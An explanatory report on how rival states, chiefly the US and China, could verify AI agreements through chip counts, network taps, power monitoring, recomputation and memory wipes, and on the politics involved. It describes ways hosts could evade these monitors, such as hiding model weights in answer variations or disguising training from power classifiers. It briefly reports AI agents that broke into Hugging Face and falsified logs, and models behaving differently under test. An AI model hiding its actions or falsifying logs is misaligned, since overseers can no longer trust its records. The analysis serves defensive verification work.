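American and Soviet inspectors verified their countries' treaties mostly by counting and measuring large objects. Inspectors could also count the specialised data-centre chips that advanced AI depends on. But a limit on AI would probably restrict what people do with the chips as well as how many they have. A rival's inspectors would then have to find out what the chips had computed without learning how the host's AI systems work.

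### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to safeguard than uranium. Each one is a separate object with its own serial number, whereas uranium can get stuck in a plant's pipes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could also follow new ones from the factory. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because a developer could spread one training run over many sites, some with perhaps 5,000 chips.

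A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could send the replies from somewhere else.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Her equivalent of a nuclear plant's itemised stock list is a report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body can oblige companies to submit one. This obstacle matters less for peer inspection, since two governments could each require the reports from their own companies.

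The comparison with uranium works less well once the chips are running. Diverting uranium reduces the stock, but a chip used to train a forbidden model stays in its rack, and inspectors cannot swab it for traces. The training produces a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The operator can copy this file to another site without anything going missing from the data centre.

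The nearest thing to a material balance is an account of the chips' time:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. Many of those hours may be idle time or repairs, but a small percentage of a large total can still matter, as it does with plutonium at a large plant.

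The amount of compute that matters also changes over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still make a bomb next year, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume for planning purposes that this progress may be rapid. Inspectors who could safely ignore 360,000 chip-hours when an agreement began might not be able to ignore them three years later.

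### What a count can find

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If a share *p* of the chips on the host's list is missing and they check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a site that should have 100,000 chips.

| Missing chips | Share of the site | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | about 60 |
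| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

At large sites, the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. A host could exploit this by taking 100 chips from each of 50 such sites, 5,000 in total. Inspectors who treated the sites separately would need about 150,000 checks to have the same chance of finding a gap at every site. If they sampled from a single national list instead, about 3,000 checks would be enough to find at least one gap, although they would have to visit most of the sites.

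One missing chip would not be strong evidence of cheating, because chips fail and technicians replace them. The inspectors would ask to see the broken chip or the repair record, much as ABACC's staff ask an operator to explain a discrepancy. They would also need to test that the chips in the racks work, because the host could replace missing chips with dummies.

Inspectors count chips against a list the host provides, so a chip the host never declared won't show up as missing. They can find extra chips in a declared building by picking racks at random and comparing them with the list, but they can't do this in a building they don't know about. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips are being used for.

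Sealed cables could limit a site's ability to train big models. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any of the host's code. The host could still train a small model within one group, and methods of training over slow connections are improving.

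### Checking that a site trains nothing

A host might declare that a site only runs finished models and trains none. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, which builds verification equipment, lists this among the claims that inspectors might need to check. The same chips can do both. Running a model means calculating an answer with fixed weights, while training also involves repeatedly working backwards from the model's errors to update the weights.

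#### Network taps

The American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the gate without entering the missile plant. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar monitoring for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A gateway would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data is altered but can't be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors would receive the hashes while the host kept the data.

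Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The host would have to produce the matching data in a protected facility and show that its declared work accounts for those hashes. If the host had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, by the same formula as for missing chips.

The gateway is meant to keep a model trained inside the site from leaving unnoticed. It could not stop the training itself. The Americans at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but a model can leave in tiny pieces. A host could, for example, hide them in slight variations in the answers it sends to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a large, one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. That is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and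 the host controls every answer. Software that always produces the same answer to the same request would remove most of the variation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software.

Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published their design, but they expected a small team to be able to demonstrate it in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries about 2,500 times as much, though other engineers have built devices that filter traffic at the higher speed. The design also assumes that inspectors have found every cable and that the host has no hidden radio.

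#### Power readings

A chip's power draw also depends on the work it is doing. Chips can report their own power use, but the host controls the reporting software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained and ran 17 openly available models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and doing non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

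They then disguised the training in four ways. An improved classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even without examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary use, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would be hard to identify work from power readings if a state was trying to hide it.

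Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble the recording, instead of looking for training. This method caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows of hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

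One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip at a 100,000-chip site produced alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. With probes on 300 randomly chosen chips, they would still receive about 34. Kimpson compares an alarm to an IAEA anomaly, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself show a violation. Inspectors could not open 34 inquiries an hour, so they would have to ignore isolated alarms and follow up persistent ones, and a patient host could exploit that.

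The host could also tamper with the reference recording in Kimpson's method, because it controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training, without raising more false alarms. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Kimpson describes another approach, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which inspectors record the reference on their own chips. The host then cannot corrupt it, but the readings have to match across machines.

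A single meter on the site's power supply would be much easier to install. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise in the paper varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but 87 percent of the disguised runs were still detectable over a whole day. In a small training experiment, training with the disguise took 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

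All the power traces in these tests were simulated, and real sites may be noisier. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also flatten the rhythm. Power companies already want data centres to smooth their demand, so a host would have an innocent reason to install them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter on the batteries, because they would have to charge and discharge at the same rhythm.

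More detailed readings could reveal more to a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights and even users' text. A host could reasonably object to a rival's probe that takes millions of readings a second. A site meter that takes a few readings a second probably reveals little more than how busy the site is.

#### Recomputing a sample

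Inspectors can test the host's declarations more directly by repeating some of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a version of this for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. The customer would rerun blocks of the computation in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner, and would compare the results with the recorded hashes and values, allowing for small rounding differences.

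If inspectors rerun declared computations and get the same results, the host described those computations correctly. Rerunning them also shows how long they should take. If a day's declared work takes only 15 hours on the same chips, the host has to explain the other nine hours. Kimpson cites related research in which inspectors who could rerun the declared work could use power readings to set a much tighter upper limit on how much computing was hidden.

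This check puts more of the host's secrets at risk than the others because it requires the model itself and real user requests. It would therefore have to take place somewhere that neither side controls alone.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines recomputation and network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has installed verification equipment on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. Because that team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, its results are more useful to a suspicious government than results from the equipment's builder. Amodo's post, written after late July 2026, contains no results from either project, so the best measured results still come from tests on a single chip.

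#### Memory wipes

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the host has to store the partly trained model throughout. If inspectors can make the host erase everything on its machines, hidden training has to start again unless the host can bring a copy back in. To check that a machine is empty, inspectors can fill its memory with random data and ask for all of it back, because a machine still holding a model would not have room for all the data.

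Memory wipes reveal almost nothing, but they take time. According to *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on Amodo's newsletter, a full wipe of Nvidia's GB200 system takes about 24 hours because disks write slowly. Leaving out the disks would cut this to an estimated 43 minutes for each tray of chips. A weekly full wipe would take up a seventh of the host's computing time, while the short version would take up less than half a percent. But a host would most likely keep a half-trained model on the disks, so inspectors who didn't wipe them would have to remove them or put a network tap between them and the chips. Work on wipes has reached initial experiments on H200 chips.

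Even if all these checks confirmed that a site trained no models, the site could help its owner build a more powerful model elsewhere, for example by writing research code or producing training data. A rival might therefore want to know which model the site was running. Recomputation could identify the model if the host had registered its hash in advance, but chip counts and site power meters could not.

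### Who supplies the equipment

All these checks need equipment in or next to the host's data centre, and two rivals would have trouble agreeing on who should supply it. If the inspecting state brings the network tap, the host will worry that it copies traffic and sends it home, and the inspectors could worry that the host altered it after they left. If the host supplies the tap, the inspectors will worry that it is rigged to give the readings the host wants.

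Under the INF Treaty, each side kept a print of every photograph. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that does something similar for data. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, would give each side a copy of the same signal. The inspectors' processor would compute the hashes, and the host could check on its own copy that nothing else was leaving.

The hashes would then pass through a device, controlled by the host, that sends them at regular intervals so that a spy could not hide a message in tiny delays. The inspectors would have their own splitter after that device to check that the host had not altered the hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side would commit to a secret number before either revealed its own, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could choose the result. Both sides would have to trust the splitters, but these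 are much simpler to examine than a processor.

Avoiding shared processors is an advantage because they are very hard to inspect. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who could alter the silicon itself.

The two sides could also build a batch of identical devices, pick one at random to install, and take the rest apart. If a state tampered with one device in a batch of ten, that device would have a one-in-ten chance of being installed. If it tampered with more, the other side would have at least one to examine. This works well for circuit boards and software, but less well for changes inside a chip, which an examiner might not notice.

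Recomputation requires a facility that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides verify, along with purpose-built equipment at the inspected sites. The host would bring its model and data to the data centre, computers there would rerun a sample of the work, and only the verdict would leave. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They also warn that the secure enclaves in existing AI chips may not withstand a determined state, so for now the facility's security would depend mostly on physical barriers, staff and searches at the entrance.

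ABACC and the IAEA solved an easier version of this problem with joint procedures for their shared cameras. Rivals inspecting AI could copy much of this, including rules about who must be present when a technician opens a device. But ABACC and the IAEA are both inspectors and both want the cameras to work, whereas an AI site's host would co-own the device and might benefit if it failed. A network tap would also handle everything that users and the model send each other, while a camera pointed at sealed containers records little worth stealing. Brazil could protect its centrifuges with panels, but an AI company would have to rely on the mathematics of the hash and on having checked the device to protect its data.

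Equipment that two rivals have built and checked together would be less convincing to other governments, which would have to consider whether the two might agree to overlook something. Another splitter could send the same hashes to a third state or an international body without revealing more than the partner learns. But the hashes would be of little use to that third party unless it could also choose which ones to challenge and send its own people to the room where the host has to answer.

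## Whether the United States and China could inspect each other's AI

Network taps and power meters are useful only if governments have agreed on a limit for inspectors to check. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had set no limit on developing it. They also lacked most of the conditions that helped Brazil and Argentina accept each other's inspectors.

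### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments had held none since May 2024. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had said that trade negotiators were taking over the subject because they already met often, and had expected the talks to lean towards matters such as export controls.

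Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The American list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese list has the same two items, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Neither passage on AI mentions inspection, verification or access to data centres. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

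On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" that day (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

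The evidence for this agreement comes mostly from American officials. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Official Chinese accounts record only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

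An inspector would struggle to check it. A military may keep a record of who approved a strike, but the record would be in the command systems it guards most closely. The record also wouldn't show whether the officer had thought about the decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

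The agreement may work without inspection, though. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) discusses a similar statement from 2024, in which President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side thought this restraint was sensible whatever the other did. Inspection matters more for promises that a government would gain by breaking, such as a cap on the compute it uses to train its best models.

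Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November with a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

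### How far the earlier conditions apply

Six conditions made inspection easier in at least some of the earlier cases. The United States and China meet few of them.

| Condition | Brazil and Argentina, 1990 | United States and Soviet Union, 1987 | United States and China, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality | Both could enrich uranium | Both had large nuclear arsenals | United States claims a lead of a year or more |
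| Political quarrel settled | Dam dispute settled in 1979 | No | No |
| Contact between technicians | Regular since 1977 | Little outside negotiations | Shrinking |
| Something to gain from outsiders | Investment and technology | Support from European allies | Little |
| Little advantage given up | Centrifuges could stay covered | Inspectors saw missiles from outside | Depends on the check |
| Body to absorb disputes | ABACC, from 1991 | Special Verification Commission | None for AI |

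Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile sites without settling their rivalry and without long friendships between their engineers, so mutual inspection requires neither. But both governments wanted the limit they were checking, and they could check it without learning how the other side's missiles worked. The United States and China still need to find such a limit for AI.

Brazil became more willing to cooperate once it had caught up with Argentina in enrichment. The United States and China do not agree on how close they are. In September, Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, a model from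 the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to American models. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

When one country leads in AI, it is hard to design a limit both sides would accept. Suppose American developers are a year ahead. If both countries freeze their AI development, China stays a year behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If both accept a ceiling at the current American level, China reaches it in about a year and the United States loses its lead.

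The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

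Being ahead doesn't always make a government refuse inspection, as Argentina showed in the 1970s. But Argentina needed to reassure its foreign suppliers, while the United States is the main source of the chips that other countries want.

The biggest political quarrel, over Taiwan, is unlikely to end soon. Before the September summit the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged Trump not to use arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip with Beijing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's approach in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce and buy time. That truce runs until 10 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told CNA that he expected more "tit-for-tat" after the new Congress convened. Inspections would still be possible during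 a quarrel like this, but either government would have a ready reason to suspend them, as Russia did with the war in Ukraine.

Chinese and American researchers also have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, Xiao reports, and some need reassurance that attending won't make later travel harder. Unofficial meetings continue, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Brazilian and Argentine nuclear engineers worked for state commissions that could negotiate with each other, but most people who understand advanced AI work for companies or universities, which cannot make agreements between governments.

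Brazil and Argentina hoped that inspection would bring them foreign investment and technology. No outsider could offer the United States or China as much, because each mainly wants things that the other controls. China wants access to advanced American chips, and the United States wants Chinese rare earths. Inspection could be part of a trade. The United States might license chips for China on condition that American inspectors could check that the chips stayed in civil data centres. China has accepted similar terms from nuclear suppliers.

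MacCarthy and Schonander advise against trading chips for Chinese concessions in the AI talks. Chips may also be losing their value as an inducement. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Trump told Fox News that the newer Blackwell chips might be available to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, but China may need them less by then.

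Some inspections would give up more advantage than others. Counting chips reveals little, while rerunning a computation requires the model itself. Each government also distrusts the other's technology. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. The Trump administration has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds, so it is unlikely to welcome a Chinese network tap in an American data centre.

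The two countries do have a new body for handling trade disputes, the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed on in May. It began operating in late September, and its agriculture working group first met on 23 and 24 November, six months after the presidents' agreement, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body for AI that would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for incident warnings and review incidents afterwards. They base it partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea and in the air. The precedent is sensible but fragile, because a body that stops meeting when relations are bad cannot handle the most important disputes. China cancelled the military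 meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

### Whether verification can come before trust

Some Chinese scholars argue that the two countries should not wait for better relations. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. Dong, who also works at Tsinghua's security research centre, thinks both governments have reasonable complaints, because Beijing cannot separate safety standards written around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and Chinese safety pledges without external verification do little to reassure Washington.

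Dong proposes building methods of proof that neither side controls. Independent testers would check a model for dangerous abilities before release, using tests that others could repeat. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something had happened without revealing the model's weights. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore would decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

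This is a good plan for the tools. American inspectors worked at Votkinsk without trusting their hosts, but only after the two governments had agreed to destroy a class of missiles. Verification equipment can make that kind of agreement easier to reach, but it can't create one. There is still a case for starting on the equipment now, because it could take years to develop, and the United States and China would otherwise have to wait for it after agreeing on a limit.

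Dong's proposals also depend on the developer submitting the right model. A government could cheat by submitting one model for testing and secretly training another, so inspectors would need to account for chips as well. Dong notes that a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and concludes that verification has to be continuous.

MacCarthy and Schonander want much less from the talks. They think officials should exchange information about testing and controlling models, and that neither side should make its actions conditional on the other's. Red lines might come later, after the two sides have built some confidence. This avoids the problem of unequal power because neither country gives anything up, but it also leaves no commitments to inspect.

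Most of the experts VOA interviewed expected, at best, a mechanism for incident warnings. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Events in November support his view so far. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Chinese officials saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

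Even a warning system could face the problem of verification. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company shuts down a hospital in Shanghai, and Washington tells Beijing it was an accident. Beijing must decide quickly whether to believe this. The agent's logs would help if Beijing could trust them, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Records of the kind Dong describes would be more useful.

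The post-incident review that Godek and Elmgren propose could therefore become the first small peer inspection of AI. Chinese and American experts could together examine the records of one event that both governments already knew about, and neither government would have to accept a limit on its AI. A company would still object to showing its system to a rival country's experts, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on what the records would contain.

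### Three ways to organise inspections

If the United States and China did agree on a limit, such as a maximum number of chips per site, they could use direct mutual inspection, a joint inspectorate modelled on ABACC, or either one with an external body added. The differences between these options become clear when something looks wrong. Suppose inspectors look for 300 chips at a Chinese site and cannot find four, and the operator says the four are being repaired.

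Under direct mutual inspection, American officials would report the four missing chips to Washington. If the administration is divided, officials who dislike the agreement could leak the report. The risk is real, since Bessent publicly complained in November about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting chip exports. Washington and Moscow lived with this risk because missiles are large and few, so an anomaly was usually easy to resolve. But data centres constantly replace failed chips, so innocent anomalies would be common.

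Direct inspection is still the easiest to start because it needs no new organisation. The two countries could begin with a few sites and stop if it went badly.

The United States and China would have to decide how many visits each side gets. If the United States declared 100 large sites and China 40, and each side could make ten visits a year, a given Chinese site would have a 25 percent chance of a visit and an American one 10 percent. China would need 25 visits to get the same coverage, so American data centres would receive more foreign officials than Chinese ones. In the INF Treaty, both sides accepted that the country with more missiles would receive more inspections.

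In a joint inspectorate, a Chinese and an American officer would ask for the repair records together, and would take the matter to a joint commission only if they found no explanation. This would filter out most false alarms, as it does at ABACC. But a cheating government could use its half of the staff to slow the inquiry and its commissioners to block a finding. The United States and China would have much more to lose from a late warning of a real violation than Brazil and Argentina did.

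Staffing would also be harder than at ABACC, which borrows inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 100 such engineers would cost at least $50 million a year, about ten times ABACC's budget. Two rich governments could afford this, and counting chips takes fewer specialists than testing models. Borrowing engineers would be a bigger problem, because they would return to companies that compete with the ones they had inspected. A joint AI inspectorate would need permanent staff like Euratom's, or at least a long waiting period before inspectors could return to the industry.

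An external body could reduce some of these problems. It might receive the same records as the two countries' inspectors and choose a share of the sites and chips to check. If the joint commission split evenly over the missing chips, the external body could still publish a finding. It could also continue some inspections after the two governments stopped cooperating, but only if both had given it a separate right of access.

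No suitable organisation exists yet. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In 2024 a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and testing methods, but it excluded China. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington see as a rival to the American-led Pax Silica partnership on technology supply chains. Both governments would have to accept the same outside inspectors, which neither has yet done for AI.

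The most realistic of these designs is therefore for the United States and China to inspect each other directly for compliance with a narrow limit, perhaps with a small joint office to deal with anomalies before they reach ministers. A full joint inspectorate would make more sense if the two countries had agreed on a wide set of limits and intended to keep them for decades.

### How other countries could trust the result

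Other countries would care about such an agreement because powerful AI systems in either country could affect them. If the United States and China inspected each other directly, other governments would have to rely on what those two governments chose to tell them, as European governments did with the INF Treaty. A joint inspectorate could publish an annual report, as ABACC does, but nobody from a third country would have taken part in the inspections.

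The two countries' rivalry would somewhat reassure other countries, unless both governments wanted to relax the limit without admitting it. Other countries might also suspect that the two had agreed on rules to protect their lead, and honest inspection wouldn't remove that suspicion because the complaint would be about the rules themselves.

Third countries would have some leverage, however. Chinese and American companies can rent chips abroad, so either side could move forbidden training to a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Inspectors would need Malaysia's consent to visit it, just as American and Soviet inspectors needed the consent of countries that hosted missiles. In return, Malaysia could ask for a copy of the findings, or for its own officials to join the visits. China made AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026), and those governments might press Beijing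 for the same.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Uppsala team that studied inspection in 33 treaties, argue that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. One reason is that hundreds of mutual visits would be difficult to organise. Another is that they think AI will require constant monitoring, and inspectors from institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the treaty parties. They propose a network that collects data on power use, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would check anomalies in person and routinely visit the most important sites.

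They also want unusual compute use to trigger an inspection automatically. Under many treaties, inspectors can make a challenge visit only after one state accuses another, and the team finds that states tend not to accuse a suspect that has a powerful protector. In an AI agreement, the suspect could be the United States or China itself. An automatic trigger would help a small country that did not dare accuse either of them. But the inspectorate would still need the suspect's government to let it in, and nobody could force the United States or China to do so.

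Automatic triggers would also have to produce few false alarms, or inspectors would spend their time investigating faults such as broken power meters. The limits would need frequent revision, since the team expects AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. The rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, have stayed largely the same since 1997. An institution with its own technical staff could propose revisions more regularly than two governments that meet when relations allow, though its members would still have to approve them.

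The Uppsala team leaves aside whether relations between the United States and China would permit such a treaty, but its data suggest a more modest start. It found ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and other monitoring, and seven that ban concealment, all in treaties between two states. The United States and China could promise not to hide large data centres from each other's satellites without admitting inspectors. This would help each find the other's undeclared sites, which counting declared chips cannot do. Other countries with satellites could check the same sites.

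### Inspection among allies

The United States might find it easier to begin with its allies, as Western European countries did with Euratom. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on advanced AI and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most powerful models in a joint project.

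Access to chips would be the inducement to accept inspection, as access to nuclear fuel was in Euratom. Belfield argues that suppliers have even more leverage over chips, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive nuclear goods he compares have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. His proposals assume that AI progress will continue to depend on large amounts of compute, and they would become less useful if developers learned to train powerful models with much less.

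Such a body could be useful immediately because of the American rule of 16 November. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil might prefer regular inspections to applying for a licence for each shipment. Inspectors could check whether the chips were still in the declared data centres and who was renting them. The inspections would be meant to satisfy the United States, which would have reason to trust them if its own officials took part.

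It is much less certain whether the United States would open its own data centres to inspection, as nuclear-armed France opened its civil plants to Euratom. If an allied inspectorate exempted companies with American headquarters, as the November rule does, its other members would be accepting supervision by the United States.

China would probably object to inspection among allies, as the Soviet Union objected to Euratom, because friendly governments would be certifying each other. It could set up its own system with its partners, leaving the two groups without a common inspectorate. An allied body could still help prepare for an agreement with China, because its inspectors would gain experience and find faults in the equipment. If it kept its records in a form that outsiders could sample, Chinese inspectors could later check its findings, much as the IAEA checks Euratom's.

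### Tests between companies

AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American rivals, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their findings in August. Among other things, they tested whether the models would help with harmful requests or flatter users.

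Each company had the skill to find faults in the other's models and a commercial motive to look for them, much as rival states would in direct mutual inspection. But the testers examined only how released models responded, not data centres or unreleased models, so the exercise could not have revealed a secret training run. Both companies also volunteered and could have declined to repeat the exercise.

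An exchange of this kind between American and Chinese companies would be unequal. Chinese companies release almost all their models openly, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so American testers can download them without asking. Most leading American models are closed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the US government was still limiting its successor, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

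Mutual testing would therefore require the larger concession from the United States. Testers could work in a third country while both companies watched, and send questions to a model without receiving a copy of it. That would protect the weights, but a Chinese tester might still learn how to make the model find vulnerabilities. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would avoid this risk because each country would continue to test its own models, but it would not give either government much more reason to believe the other's results.
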